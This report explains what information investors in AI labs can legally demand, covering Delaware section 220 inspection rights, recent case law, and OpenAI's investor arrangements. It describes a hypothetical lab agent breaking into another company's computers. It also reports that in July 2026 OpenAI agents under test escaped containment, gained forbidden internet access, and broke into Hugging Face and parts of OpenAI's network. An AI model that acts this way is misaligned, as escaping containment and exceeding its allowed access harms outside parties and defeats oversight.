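Investors who buy shares get more information from the stock purchase agreement, in which the company makes statements of fact about itself and lists any exceptions. According to Baker Donelson, the privacy section of the 2024 version covers compliance with laws on AI and automated decision-making. A lab that had broken such a law might therefore have to list the violation, but a dangerous test result that broke no law would not belong there.

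If the company considers selling itself, another optional clause in the investors' rights agreement requires it to share draft deal documents with a lawyer for the investors and with that lawyer's clients. Buyers often insist on a list of lawsuits and other known problems, so a serious incident could appear in those drafts.

### A funding round three weeks after an incident

In the earlier example, a lab's AI agent broke into another company's computers on January 5, 2027. The lab took a product offline for a week, and on January 20 it received a letter threatening a lawsuit. Suppose that on January 26 the lab asks stockholders to approve $10 billion of new preferred stock, at a price it agreed with the buyers in December. If the lab is ever sold, the new holders will get their money back before the existing preferred stockholders, who have invested $30 billion.

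The lab must explain the terms of the new stock and how they affect existing holders. It must also disclose directors' personal interests, such as when a director's fund is buying the shares.

It is less obvious whether the lab must disclose the incident. The lab could argue that the incident gives existing holders no reason to vote against the deal, because if the break-in has made the lab less valuable, the buyers are overpaying and the existing holders benefit.

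But the new stock also ranks ahead of the existing preferred stock. If the lab later sold for $30 billion, the new holders would take $10 billion, and the existing preferred stockholders would share $20 billion, or about 67 cents for each dollar they invested. Without the new stock, the same sale would have repaid them in full. The new money might make such a poor outcome less likely, but holders can't judge the trade without knowing how big the risk is. An incident that could lead to a large lawsuit or drive away customers affects that risk. The buyers might also withdraw or sue if the lab had hidden the break-in from them.

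The lab would therefore be unwise to leave out the break-in, the outage or the threatened lawsuit. One paragraph might be enough to say that an agent left a test environment and entered another company's systems, that the lab suspended a product for a week, and that it has received a legal threat but cannot yet estimate the cost.

The lab could probably leave out most of the safety evidence behind that paragraph, including the dated log, the full test results and the engineers' names. It could also withhold its lawyers' advice on the threatened lawsuit. It would not have to accuse its managers of carelessness, or mention a researcher who had warned that the test environment was insecure, unless the omission made the rest of the account misleading.

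That exception can require the lab to disclose more detail. Suppose the lab writes that it "contained the incident promptly", but according to the log, nobody noticed the agent for two days. The lab would have to mention the delay or remove the claim. It also could not write that staff had found the test environment secure without mentioning the researcher's warning. A careful lawyer would probably delete both reassuring sentences, and the investors would not learn about the delay or the warning.

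An investor with enough votes can ask for more information than the law requires a lab to share. If a lab needs consent from holders of 60% of its preferred stock to issue new shares, a fund with 41% of the preferred can block the deal. Before consenting, the fund could ask to read the incident log and question the head of testing. The lab could ignore the same request from a fund with 5% if enough other holders consented.

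The larger fund's power also has limits. The lab might borrow the money instead, although that could need consent too. If the lab is running out of cash, blocking the round could damage the fund's own investment. Knowing this, the lab might offer a private briefing instead of sharing the log.

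## Demanding records under Delaware law

Unlike the contractual rights, section 220 requires no minimum stake, so even a small stockholder can use it. The company can require the stockholder to keep the records confidential, but it can't refuse a valid demand only because the records are confidential. In that respect the statute is stronger than the inspection clause in the NVCA form. But under that form investors also waive section 220 until the company goes public, so an investor in a private lab first has to check whether it still has the right.

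### Whether a waiver holds

Delaware courts let stockholders give up statutory rights by contract if the wording is clear and affirmative and the person who signed acted knowingly and voluntarily. In the leading case, Manti Holdings v. Authentix (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court enforced a waiver of appraisal, the right to have a court value one's shares after a merger. The court stressed that the stockholders were sophisticated, had lawyers and bargaining power, and received something valuable in return.

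A clearly worded waiver of statutory information rights is not always enforceable. In *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc* (Mitchell, 2026), a healthcare executive worked as a consultant for a private company and received stock options under a ten-page agreement with a section headed "Waiver of Statutory Information Rights". Mitchell, a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, found the wording clear but refused to enforce the waiver. Keesling had no lawyer, nobody had negotiated or discussed the waiver, and he was unsure what stake he held. He was an accomplished executive, but there was no evidence that he had experience with venture financing documents.

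Six weeks earlier, the Delaware Court of Chancery had reached the opposite result in *Bernstein v. MyJoVE Corp* (2026). Bernstein had signed a general release of claims, negotiated through his lawyer, as part of a redemption agreement (under which a company buys back stock). The court held that the release barred his section 220 suit. According to Mitchell, the ruling rested on ordinary contract interpretation and did not apply the Manti test, but the contrast between the two stockholders was still instructive.

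A court would very probably enforce the waiver against a venture fund, which looks much more like the stockholders in Manti than like Keesling. The fund is a professional investor, has lawyers, and gets preferred stock and contractual rights in the same deal. It could argue that the waiver was boilerplate, or that a lab with many willing investors offered take-it-or-leave-it terms, but neither argument seems strong because lawyers are supposed to read standard terms and a fund that dislikes them can decline to invest.

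Some stockholders have a better chance of keeping the right:

- An employee, consultant or early individual investor may have signed a waiver without a lawyer.
- An investor may have a contract with no waiver in it.
- A stockholder in a Delaware lab that has gone public is free of the NVCA waiver, although companies incorporated in Nevada or Texas follow different statutes.

A company could try to add a waiver later by majority vote, much as Palantir changed its contract to end KT4's information rights. An investor that voted against the change could argue that it never knowingly gave up its rights, since waivers in stockholder agreements generally require actual consent. The company would reply that the investor consented in advance when it agreed to let the majority amend the contract.

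### Making the demand

The procedure is strict. Keesling made four demands and only the last one counted, because he sent two before he owned any stock and did not make the third under oath. Under the Delaware Code, a stockholder has to do the following:

1. Own stock on the date of the demand. Someone whose shares are in a nominee's name must attach proof of ownership. The members of a pooled vehicle probably don't qualify, because they own part of the vehicle and not the lab's shares.
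2. Put the demand in writing and swear to it, which can mean signing a statement under penalty of perjury. If a lawyer sends the demand, it must include a power of attorney.
3. State a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to the person's interest as a stockholder.
4. Describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity", and ask only for records specifically related to the purpose.
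5. Send the demand to the company's registered office in Delaware or its main place of business.
6. Wait five business days. If the company refuses or doesn't reply in that time, the stockholder can sue in the Court of Chancery.

Small procedural mistakes can defeat a demand. In Floreani v. FloSports, which the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on in November 2025, members of a family wanted to value their shares in a closely held business. The company rejected their second demand partly because they had signed the supporting affidavits two weeks before the date of the demand, according to the law firm Morris James (2026). McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* concludes that a stockholder can lose the inspection by failing to swear to the final version of the demand or by suing before the five days are up.

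The stated purpose deserves the most care, because a stockholder can't add another in court. Keesling tried to add an inquiry into the company's exposure to legal claims, and Mitchell refused to consider it as part of the demand. Courts regularly accept valuing one's shares and investigating possible mismanagement as purposes. A general wish to know whether a model is dangerous would probably fail, since any member of the public might share it.

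An investor does not lose the right to demand records by also caring about public safety. In *Peter J. Trematerra v. The Affinity Project, Inc* (Hume, 2025), the company argued that an investor's real aim was to force it to buy back his shares. Hume, another Chancery magistrate, explained that a secondary improper purpose does not defeat a demand. The company has to prove that the stated purpose is a pretense and that the main purpose is improper.

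A stockholder must describe the records sought with reasonable particularity. *Robert F. Moran v. Unation, Inc* (Wright, 2025), the first decision to interpret the current statute in detail, held that this standard "does not impose a high threshold". The demand must let the company understand why the stockholder wants to inspect and what sort of documents to look for. An investor could therefore ask for "board papers on the release of the model" without knowing their titles or dates.

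Suing for records takes months and costs a lot compared with the value of a small stake. World Class Health warned Keesling that it expected to spend more than $300,000 on a case, and offered him $200,000 for all his shares. He sued in February 2026 and got a ruling in August, while Trematerra sued in August 2025 and got one in December. Each side normally pays its own legal fees, unless one side litigates in bad faith.

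### The nine kinds of record

Until 2025, section 220 did not define "books and records", and a court could order a company to produce emails if the stockholder needed them, as it did for KT4. In March 2025 Delaware's governor signed Senate Bill 21, which limited the term to nine kinds of document:

- the charter, with any agreement it incorporates
- the current bylaws, which are the company's internal rules
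- minutes of stockholder meetings and signed stockholder consents from the past three years
- written communications to stockholders generally from the past three years
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action the board or a committee took
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with actions it took
- annual financial statements for the past three years
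- agreements under section 122(18), which give particular stockholders certain powers over the company
- questionnaires that directors and officers fill in about their independence

Board minutes and board materials are the records most likely to contain safety evidence. The statute sets no time limit on either, although Wright limited Moran to three years of these records because his complaint concerned events from 2023 onward. Communications to stockholders would include a public benefit corporation's periodic statement, which its stockholders should already have. The section 122(18) agreements might show that another investor had negotiated a veto, but they would not normally describe a test or an incident.

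A stockholder can also ask for a subsidiary's books and records if the parent has them or could use its control to get them. In the second case, the stockholder can't inspect the records if doing so would breach an agreement with an outside party, or if the subsidiary could lawfully refuse to give them to the parent. This matters when a lab keeps its model business in a separate company with its own board.

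The 2025 act still stands after a constitutional challenge. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld sections 1 and 3 in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). Section 1 covers deals in which directors or controlling stockholders have a conflict of interest, and section 3 sets out when the act applies. Wright noted that the challengers had not attacked section 2, which contains the inspection rules. The new rules cover demands made after February 17, 2025, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

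### Missing records and compelling need

The statute gives stockholders two ways to reach documents outside the list. The first applies when a company has no board minutes, stockholder minutes or annual financial statements. The court can then order it to produce a "functional equivalent", but only as far as the stockholder's purpose requires. Listed companies must also produce an equivalent if they lack independence questionnaires.

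Wright defined a functional equivalent as a document that, alone or with others, contains substantially the same information as the missing record and would lead a reasonable reader to substantially the same conclusions. If a lab's directors approved a release by email and nobody wrote minutes, the emails should qualify.

This rule does not cover missing board papers. If executives brief the directors orally and the company keeps minutes, even a single line, the stockholder can't use the rule to get the notes or test data behind the briefing.

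The other route lets a stockholder seek any specific record, but the burden of proof is much heavier. The stockholder must show a "compelling need" for the record and prove by clear and convincing evidence that it is "necessary and essential" to their purpose. Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable, while the usual civil standard requires only that it be more likely than not.

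Wright found a compelling need where the records are pivotal to the stockholder's purpose and the stockholder can't get the information from the nine kinds of document or anywhere else. Wright rejected the reading that stockholders must identify each memo by author and date, because they would then need long, intrusive searches just to learn what to ask for. Stockholders also don't have to prove the compelling need in the demand. They can do that at trial, after limited discovery about which records exist and who holds them.

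The magistrates differ slightly on how hard it is to show a compelling need. Wright doubted that compelling need adds anything to the requirement that a record be necessary and essential. Hume thought the word "compelling" raised the standard above the "demonstrated need" that courts used to require. The difference did not affect either result, but it could matter to an investor with a borderline case.

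### What three private-company investors received

Robert Moran was the largest outside stockholder of Unation, an events platform, and had been its chief executive. He had bought shares at $6 each, and the company later sold shares at $3. Moran said the chairman had withheld financial information from him even while Moran was chief executive. He asked for 12 categories of records and got nearly everything, including board minutes and papers, ownership tables, tax returns, valuation documents and a fourth year of audited accounts.

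But Unation never sent a lawyer to defend the case. Wright therefore accepted the facts in Moran's complaint as true and did not want to reward the company for staying away. A lab with good lawyers would contest every step, so Moran's success is better evidence of what the statute means than of an investor's chances of getting records.

Peter Trematerra's case is a better guide because the company contested it. Entities he controlled invested about $1.5 million in preferred stock of The Affinity Project, a software company, in 2016 and 2017. He asked for 25 categories of records. Hume let him have five to value his stake: the stock ledger, annual financial statements, tax returns, valuations, and documents showing current assets and liabilities. The last three were not on the statutory list, so Trematerra had to meet the compelling-need test for them, which he did.

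Hume did not let Trematerra see the board minutes, budgets or forecasts. Minutes are on the list, but Trematerra's demand to investigate wrongdoing had failed, and Hume did not find that the minutes related to valuation. The ruling makes valuation look like a weak basis for demanding safety evidence. An investor might argue that a dangerous test result affects the value of its shares, but a court can decide that accounts and appraisals are enough to value them.

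Keesling had more success with board records because Mitchell accepted his purpose of investigating mismanagement. World Class Health had to produce minutes and board papers on several subjects, including two funding rounds, along with investor presentations that the board had considered. Mitchell refused him emails, text messages and personnel files that had not gone to the board.

World Class Health also had to certify in writing if it had no board records on certain subjects. If a lab certified that it had no board minutes on model testing, an investor would have good evidence that the directors did not discuss it.

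### Evidence of wrongdoing

KT4 had to show a "credible basis" before it could investigate wrongdoing. This is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law, but not every stockholder meets it. Hume compared Trematerra's evidence with the evidence in an earlier case against AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor. The stockholders in that case could point to many government investigations and lawsuits over opioids, and an offer to settle for about $10 billion.

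Trematerra's evidence was a series of cheerful text messages from the chief executive about hospital clients, a new investor and meetings with a federal health agency. The shares had nevertheless barely risen in eight years. Hume ruled that "an optimistic outlook is not tantamount to wrongdoing". Otherwise, stockholders could demand an investigation whenever a company performed worse than its publicity suggested.

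The same reasoning would weaken the case of an investor whose only complaint is that a lab's safety work fell short of its ambitions. A statement like "We aim to lead the industry in testing" is about as firm as the messages to Trematerra. The investor would have a stronger case if the lab had made a specific factual claim that turned out to be false, such as that outside experts had tested a model before its release. A regulator's investigation or a lawsuit would also help.

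Press reports are often the only evidence outsiders have. The Delaware Supreme Court made such evidence easier to use on March 25, 2026, in a case brought for Rhode Island's public pension fund against the media company Paramount. News reports had said that Paramount's controlling stockholder was seeking buyers who would pay extra for its shares. The fund wanted to know whether the controlling stockholder had put its own interests ahead of those of other stockholders.

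The fund used 47 news reports at trial, some published after its demand and some based on confidential sources. According to Prickett Jones (2026), the firm that represented the fund, a magistrate rejected the reports as unreliable hearsay, but a Chancery judge accepted them. The Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision by three votes to two.

Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Rules in Section 220* (2026) explains that the ruling keeps the general rule, which normally limits a stockholder to the evidence in the demand and the evidence available when the stockholder made it. A court may consider later evidence if it is critical to whether the stockholder has a credible basis and does not unfairly harm the company. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Use of Post-Demand Evidence in Section 220 Actions* notes that such evidence can include SEC filings and news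 articles.

The judge had discretion to treat these anonymous reports as reliable, but the court did not make every such report good evidence. These came from established outlets such as The Wall Street Journal and contained details that insiders would know. Several detailed articles about a lab ignoring test results might therefore be enough, but one vague article quoting an unnamed employee might not. A careful investor would therefore attach every report it has and make a new demand if stronger evidence appears.

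### How minutes exposed missing oversight at Blue Bell and Boeing

What board minutes omit can be more useful to an investor than what they contain. In 2015, listeria bacteria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, a privately held company, led to three deaths. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Jack Marchand, a stockholder, used section 220 to get board records, then sued the directors and executives.

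Directors of Delaware corporations must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about the company's central risks. They can be personally liable if they have no such system or ignore serious warnings from it. Claims against them are very hard to win because the stockholder has to show bad faith, not just carelessness.

Marchand found the evidence he needed in Blue Bell's minutes. The company made only ice cream, yet the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that required managers to report on it. Managers had received growing evidence of contamination, but the minutes recorded no board discussion of it. The minutes of a February 2015 board meeting did not mention listeria, even though Texas officials had reported positive tests for it days earlier.

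In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because it inferred from the minutes that the board had made no effort to monitor a risk that was "mission critical" to the company. Blue Bell had argued that its managers followed food safety rules and that inspectors visited its plants, but the court said this did not show that the board itself was overseeing safety. The parties later settled for $60 million.

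After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing stockholders used section 220 to get more than 44,000 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages. These showed that no board committee was specifically responsible for airplane safety, that the full board did not regularly discuss it, and that managers mostly gave directors favorable information. Emails also showed how the chief executive reassured directors after the first crash. The Court of Chancery let the main claims against the directors proceed in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

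Marchand's demand would probably still work. His strongest evidence was in the minutes, which remain on the list. He could also show what managers knew, partly because public agencies had tested the ice cream and inspected the plants. An investor in a lab has less outside evidence of this kind and would depend more on system cards, published incident reports and the press.

The Boeing investors would receive much less today. They could still get the minutes, each committee's charter and the papers for board votes, which might be enough to show that nobody on the board was in charge of safety. To get most of the emails, they would have to prove a compelling need. Without the emails, they might know that the directors had no proper system for monitoring safety, but not what executives told the directors between meetings.

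These precedents also may not fit an AI lab. Ice cream and airplanes are subject to detailed federal safety rules, and Delaware courts are much more willing to blame directors for ignoring legal duties than for misjudging business risks. A lab could argue that few laws specify how it must test a model. An investor could reply that California's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a board that never checks whether staff follow them is ignoring a legal duty.

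In the AmerisourceBergen case, the Delaware Supreme Court held in 2020 that stockholders who want to inspect records to investigate wrongdoing generally do not have to show that the wrongdoing would support a successful lawsuit.

### A sample demand to a lab

Suppose the lab whose agent broke into another company's computers on January 5, 2027 is a private Delaware corporation. In April, two newspapers report that a researcher had warned managers in a memo that the test environment was insecure, and that the directors never saw the memo. Both cite several employees and describe the memo in detail. A state agency opens an investigation. An early investor who never signed a waiver sends a sworn demand on Monday, May 3.

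The demand could state its purpose as "To investigate whether the directors failed to oversee the safety testing of the company's models, and whether officers withheld test results or warnings from the board, from January 1, 2025 to the date of this demand." The investor would attach the articles, the agency's announcement and the lab's published safety framework. A framework that commits the lab to giving the board a report on each major model would be especially useful, because the investor could check the minutes for those reports.

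The table shows which requests fall within the list.

| Record requested | On the list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Board and committee minutes on model testing or the January incident | Yes | Minutes count whether or not the directors voted |
| The board resolution that made a committee responsible for safety | Yes | It records an action of the board |
| Papers for a board vote on releasing a model, including any summary of test results or staff objections | Yes | The board received them in connection with an action |
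| Slides from a safety briefing at which the directors did not vote | Uncertain | The list covers board materials connected with "actions taken" |
| Raw test logs | No | Staff normally keep them and do not send them to the board |
| The dated incident log | No | The same is true of the log, although minutes may describe the incident |
| Staff messages about the test environment | No | Mitchell refused Keesling similar informal messages |
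| The researcher's written warning | No | It never reached the board, but the investor may be able to show a compelling need |

The request for papers on a release vote may produce nothing, even if the lab has tested the model thoroughly, because labs often leave release decisions to officers and the board never votes. The investor should therefore also ask for papers on any vote to adopt or change the safety framework.

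The briefing slides are the most important uncertain item, because directors probably hear about safety more often than they vote on it. The investor can argue that a board acts when it accepts a report, tells managers to follow up or decides to let a release go ahead. If the minutes record that the directors "directed management to report back in June", that should count as an action. The company can answer that the drafters included all minutes but only some materials, and that "actions taken" would mean nothing if listening to a briefing were enough. The company seems to have the better argument when the board gave no instruction and made no decision at the briefing. Mitchell's order to World Class Health also tied the investor presentations to the board's approval of the funding rounds.

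Even without the slides, the investor would get the minutes of that meeting. The minutes might record only that "management gave an update on safety", which would not show whether the directors heard about the researcher's warning. A lab therefore has a reason to keep its minutes short, though very short minutes are risky for directors. If stockholders later sue, a court may infer, as in Marchand, that a subject missing from the minutes was never discussed.

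Of the documents outside the list, the researcher's warning is the one the investor has the best chance of getting. It is a single identifiable memo, and central to whether officers withheld a warning from the board. If the minutes don't mention it, the investor probably can't learn its contents from any record on the list. The company would argue that the articles already describe the memo, or that the investor can investigate the board's oversight with the minutes alone. A court could rule for either side, but the investor has a much stronger case for this memo than for thousands of staff messages.

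The incident log is a harder case. The investor could argue that only the log shows when managers learned of the break-in and how long they waited to tell the board, but a court might consider a board paper or a letter to the state agency sufficient. To get the raw test logs, the investor would have to explain why a dispute about what directors knew depends on data that no director would normally read.

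The Delaware Code lets the lab redact parts of the records that are not specifically related to the investor's purpose and set reasonable limits on how the investor uses or shares the rest. The lab can also require the investor to agree that any later complaint about the same subject incorporates all the information in the records. If the investor then quoted one damaging line from the minutes, the court could consider the rest of them when deciding whether to dismiss the case.

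If the lab does not reply by the end of May 10, the investor can sue the next day. At the pace of the Trematerra and Keesling cases, a magistrate would rule between late September and late November 2027, and either side could then ask a judge to review the decision. The investor might not read the minutes until a year after the incident.

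## OpenAI

No ordinary OpenAI investor's contract appears to have become public, so outsiders cannot check how closely it follows the NVCA form. The best evidence is a sworn statement from the chief executive, Sam Altman, along with Microsoft's announced terms and the conditions two state attorneys general obtained in 2025. These show that some investors have continuing access to confidential information and that the OpenAI Foundation chooses the company's directors. Outsiders can only infer what that information covers and whether investors waived their rights under section 220.

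### From partnership to public benefit corporation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, when it needed more money than donors would give, it set up a for-profit entity under the nonprofit's control, as Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* recounts. That entity was a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. OpenAI Global, LLC, a limited liability company, later took over its role. When Elon Musk sued, Toberoff and Parkkinen's (2024) *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* named 20 OpenAI entities besides the nonprofit. An investor's rights depended on which of these entities it had invested in.

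Investors in an LLC are members, not stockholders, so section 220 does not apply to them. Section 18-305 of Delaware's LLC law lets members request the company's tax returns, information about its finances, and other information about its affairs that is "just and reasonable". The request must have a purpose reasonably related to the member's interest. As written, this is broader than section 220's list of nine kinds of document, because a report on a dangerous model could easily count as information about the company's affairs.

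The right can be very limited in practice. The LLC's managers may withhold trade secrets and any other information they believe in good faith would harm the company if disclosed. The members' agreement can also restrict the right, from the start or through a later amendment. If the agreement lets a majority amend it, a member can lose access without consenting. Delaware's partnership law has a similar rule.

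OpenAI probably used this power. It published an extract from the LLC's agreement that warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The extract does not cover information rights, but investors who accepted that warning would probably have accepted limited reporting too.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the LLC into a new public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office sets out the terms. The change removed a cap on investors' returns that had been as high as 100 times their investment. It left the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the corporation and Microsoft with 27%, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. Employees and other investors hold the rest.

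Those investors now own stock in a Delaware corporation, which by default gives them a right to inspect records under section 220 and a right to material facts when the directors ask for their vote. The inspection right is harder to take away than the one they had as LLC members, because a stockholder generally has to agree to a waiver, but it covers fewer records. OpenAI may well have asked for waivers when investors exchanged their LLC interests for stock. Professional investors who signed one would have little chance of avoiding it.

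The restructuring also limited investors' access to board seats, the most powerful way to obtain safety evidence. The foundation has exclusive authority to appoint and remove the company's directors, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. An investor can therefore get its own director only if the foundation agrees to appoint one. Investors may still have vetoes over new stock or a sale, and OpenAI's public charter would list those vetoes.

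### What Altman swore about investors' access

During OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, newspapers reported that the company had asked investors not to back its competitors. Musk and xAI called this the "Fund No Competitors" edict. They argued that OpenAI and Microsoft were organizing an illegal boycott and asked a federal court to stop it.

Foretek (2025) reported on February 6, in *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'*, that Altman had denied under oath Musk's claim that OpenAI barred its investors from backing rivals. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes the main passage. Altman swore that he had not made investing in OpenAI conditional on staying out of rivals, and that to his knowledge nobody else at the company had. But OpenAI did tell "certain investors" who would have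 continuing access to its confidential information that it would end that access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. He said the restriction prevented misuse of sensitive information and that he understood it to be industry standard.

This is the clearest public evidence that some OpenAI investors receive information that outsiders can't get. It is also evidence that other investors don't, since the warning went only to those with continuing access. Altman did not describe the information. OpenAI's lawyers argued in the same case that key investors contribute more if they can see "proprietary information that may be competitively sensitive". That could include test results, but it could equally mean sales forecasts and product plans.

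Altman's "industry standard" claim is mostly fair, since the NVCA form has its own exclusion for competitors, but OpenAI's condition may be stricter. If a fund owned 3% of a rival lab and could name one of the lab's directors, the form would still require OpenAI to show that the fund was itself a competitor. But under the rule Altman described, the investment alone would probably be enough to deny the fund information, depending on how the contract defines "non-passive".

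Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on March 4, 2025. xAI had relied on three news articles, which she gave little weight because they were hearsay, and had no statement from an investor. Its finance chief declared that an investor in OpenAI had turned xAI down because of the edict, but xAI filed that declaration too late, and it was also hearsay. The judge found no evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a boycott. She also noted that xAI had not disputed raising more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors.

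The ruling does not establish that Altman's account is true. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that she took "no position on the ultimate issue of fact", and an injunction before trial requires much stronger evidence than a claim needs to proceed. Still, Altman made his statement under oath, and Musk's side produced no contract that contradicted it.

The trial in spring 2026 revealed little about investors' information rights, and it doesn't seem to have made public any signed agreement with an ordinary investor. It centered on whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* described that accusation in May.

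*Highlights musk v altman openai*, techyes' repost of the trial exhibits, includes a message Altman wrote while discussing a board member who had co-founded the rival lab Inflection. He wrote that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to invest in competitors, and that only a select few companies ever get to do that. The message shows that he had considered asking for more than an information cutoff. It does not show that OpenAI made the promise a condition of investing in October 2024, and an informal promise might not appear in any contract.

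### Microsoft's wider access

Microsoft is OpenAI's largest outside investor, its supplier of computing power, and a licensee of its technology. From November 2023 to July 2024, Microsoft had a longtime employee, Deannah Templeton, as an observer on OpenAI's board. Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for five years, until March 2023. Musk and xAI argued that these links were illegal, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim because both people had left OpenAI's board before the plaintiffs raised it.

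The observer seat would have given Microsoft the papers that reached OpenAI's board, apart from any exceptions the two companies agreed on. Microsoft may learn more about safety from its commercial contracts, because they put its engineers in contact with the models. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer protection agency, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It described equity stakes, revenue shares, and varying rights to be consulted on or to control some decisions. The FTC staff warned that such deals can give a cloud company sensitive technical and business information that others may not be able to get.

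Microsoft also had a formal role in safety decisions. In 2023 it described the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's panel for reviewing releases, as a joint body of the two companies. A seat on the board gives better access to information than almost any standard investor right, because members need test results to review releases. It is unclear from the public record whether the joint board still operates.

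The agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop its models, until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The research rights include models meant only for internal use, which outside investors would normally know least about.

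However, a license to use a method does not by itself give Microsoft the right to read the log of a failed test. Microsoft would have to show that an incident record counted as research, or rely on a clause the companies have not published. Parts of the deal may also have changed since. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) describes a $38 billion cap on the revenue OpenAI shares with Microsoft and notes that the terms after 2030 are undisclosed.

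Microsoft trains its own models, so it competes with OpenAI. It got this access anyway because OpenAI needed its money and data centers. A venture fund that invested $500 million would not have comparable leverage.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring, which gave them leverage that few investors have. Its original plan, from December 2024, envisioned a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. The final terms kept the nonprofit in charge and gave it several ways to learn about the company's work:

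- The foundation keeps access to the company's models and research, and to its employees, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
- Within a year, at least two foundation directors must not sit on the company's board. One of them is the chair of the Safety and Security Committee.
- That chair can still attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive, as the Associated Press reported in November 2025.
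- Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

Access to employees is especially valuable because the foundation may be able to speak to the researcher who ran a test, whereas the NVCA inspection clause covers only officers. The foundation can also act on what it learns, because it appoints the company's directors and can step in on safety through a special committee, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

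Investors get none of this information directly, because the published terms do not require the foundation to share anything with them. They benefit if the committee prevents an accident, but they may never find out that it did. The company must put public safety and security ahead of stockholders' interests, so a director could properly refuse to disclose a test result that would help investors value their shares but could also help an attacker.

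### The July 2026 break-in as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of the isolated systems meant to contain them. They broke into Hugging Face and into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

OpenAI had recorded signs of trouble before it understood what was happening. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent had forbidden internet access. Staff opened a security incident after an outage on July 5, but the leaders handling it did not know about the agents' unauthorized communication or its significance. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20 and told the public the next day.

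Investors could not have used any right to learn before July 20 that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because the company didn't know. An investor could in theory have asked in June for that month's safety reports and learned of the May observation. But it would have had no reason to ask, and nothing in the standard contract would have alerted it.

The table shows what information each right might have given investors after that, assuming that OpenAI's contracts follow the NVCA form and that its financial year ends in December.

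| Right | The internal record? | How soon | Likely form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reports | No | August 30 with monthly statements, or November 14 with quarterly ones, unless OpenAI had paused reporting for its IPO | Total costs, with no description of the incident |
| Contractual inspection | Probably not | Any time after July 21, with no fixed deadline for an answer | A conversation with an officer, or perhaps a redacted summary |
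| Board observer | In part | Late July, if management briefed the company's board promptly | A board paper or briefing, without the lawyers' advice |
| Director's inspection right | Yes | Within days or weeks, unless OpenAI objected | The log, the test records and staff messages, but only for a director |
| Consent to new stock | No | When OpenAI next asked stockholders to approve a round | A paragraph on the incident and its financial risks |
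| Section 220 | Not the log | Around the turn of the year, if OpenAI contested the demand | Board minutes, and papers for any decision the board made |

Only directors, whom the foundation chooses, have a listed right to see the whole record. Microsoft had given up its observer seat two years earlier. Its research rights might have covered the internal model behind most of the attack, but Microsoft would not have learned what the agents did in July from information about how OpenAI built the model.

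Investors with the continuing access Altman described may have done better. OpenAI could have briefed them within days, and would have had good reason to reassure any it wanted more money from. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI briefed them.

A stock market listing would not have helped in time. Altman ruled out going public in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI's confidential filing in June also let it start the process without immediately publishing detailed financial information (FOX Business, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

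State officials could press OpenAI much harder for information. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote to the company about the break-in in a letter dated August 4. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that they wanted OpenAI's records of the incident and that the company promised them a technical report. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced on August 24 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A subpoena is a legal demand that OpenAI cannot refuse merely by calling its logs confidential. But officials may keep what they receive secret, so investors might not learn anything from it.

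### What METR saw

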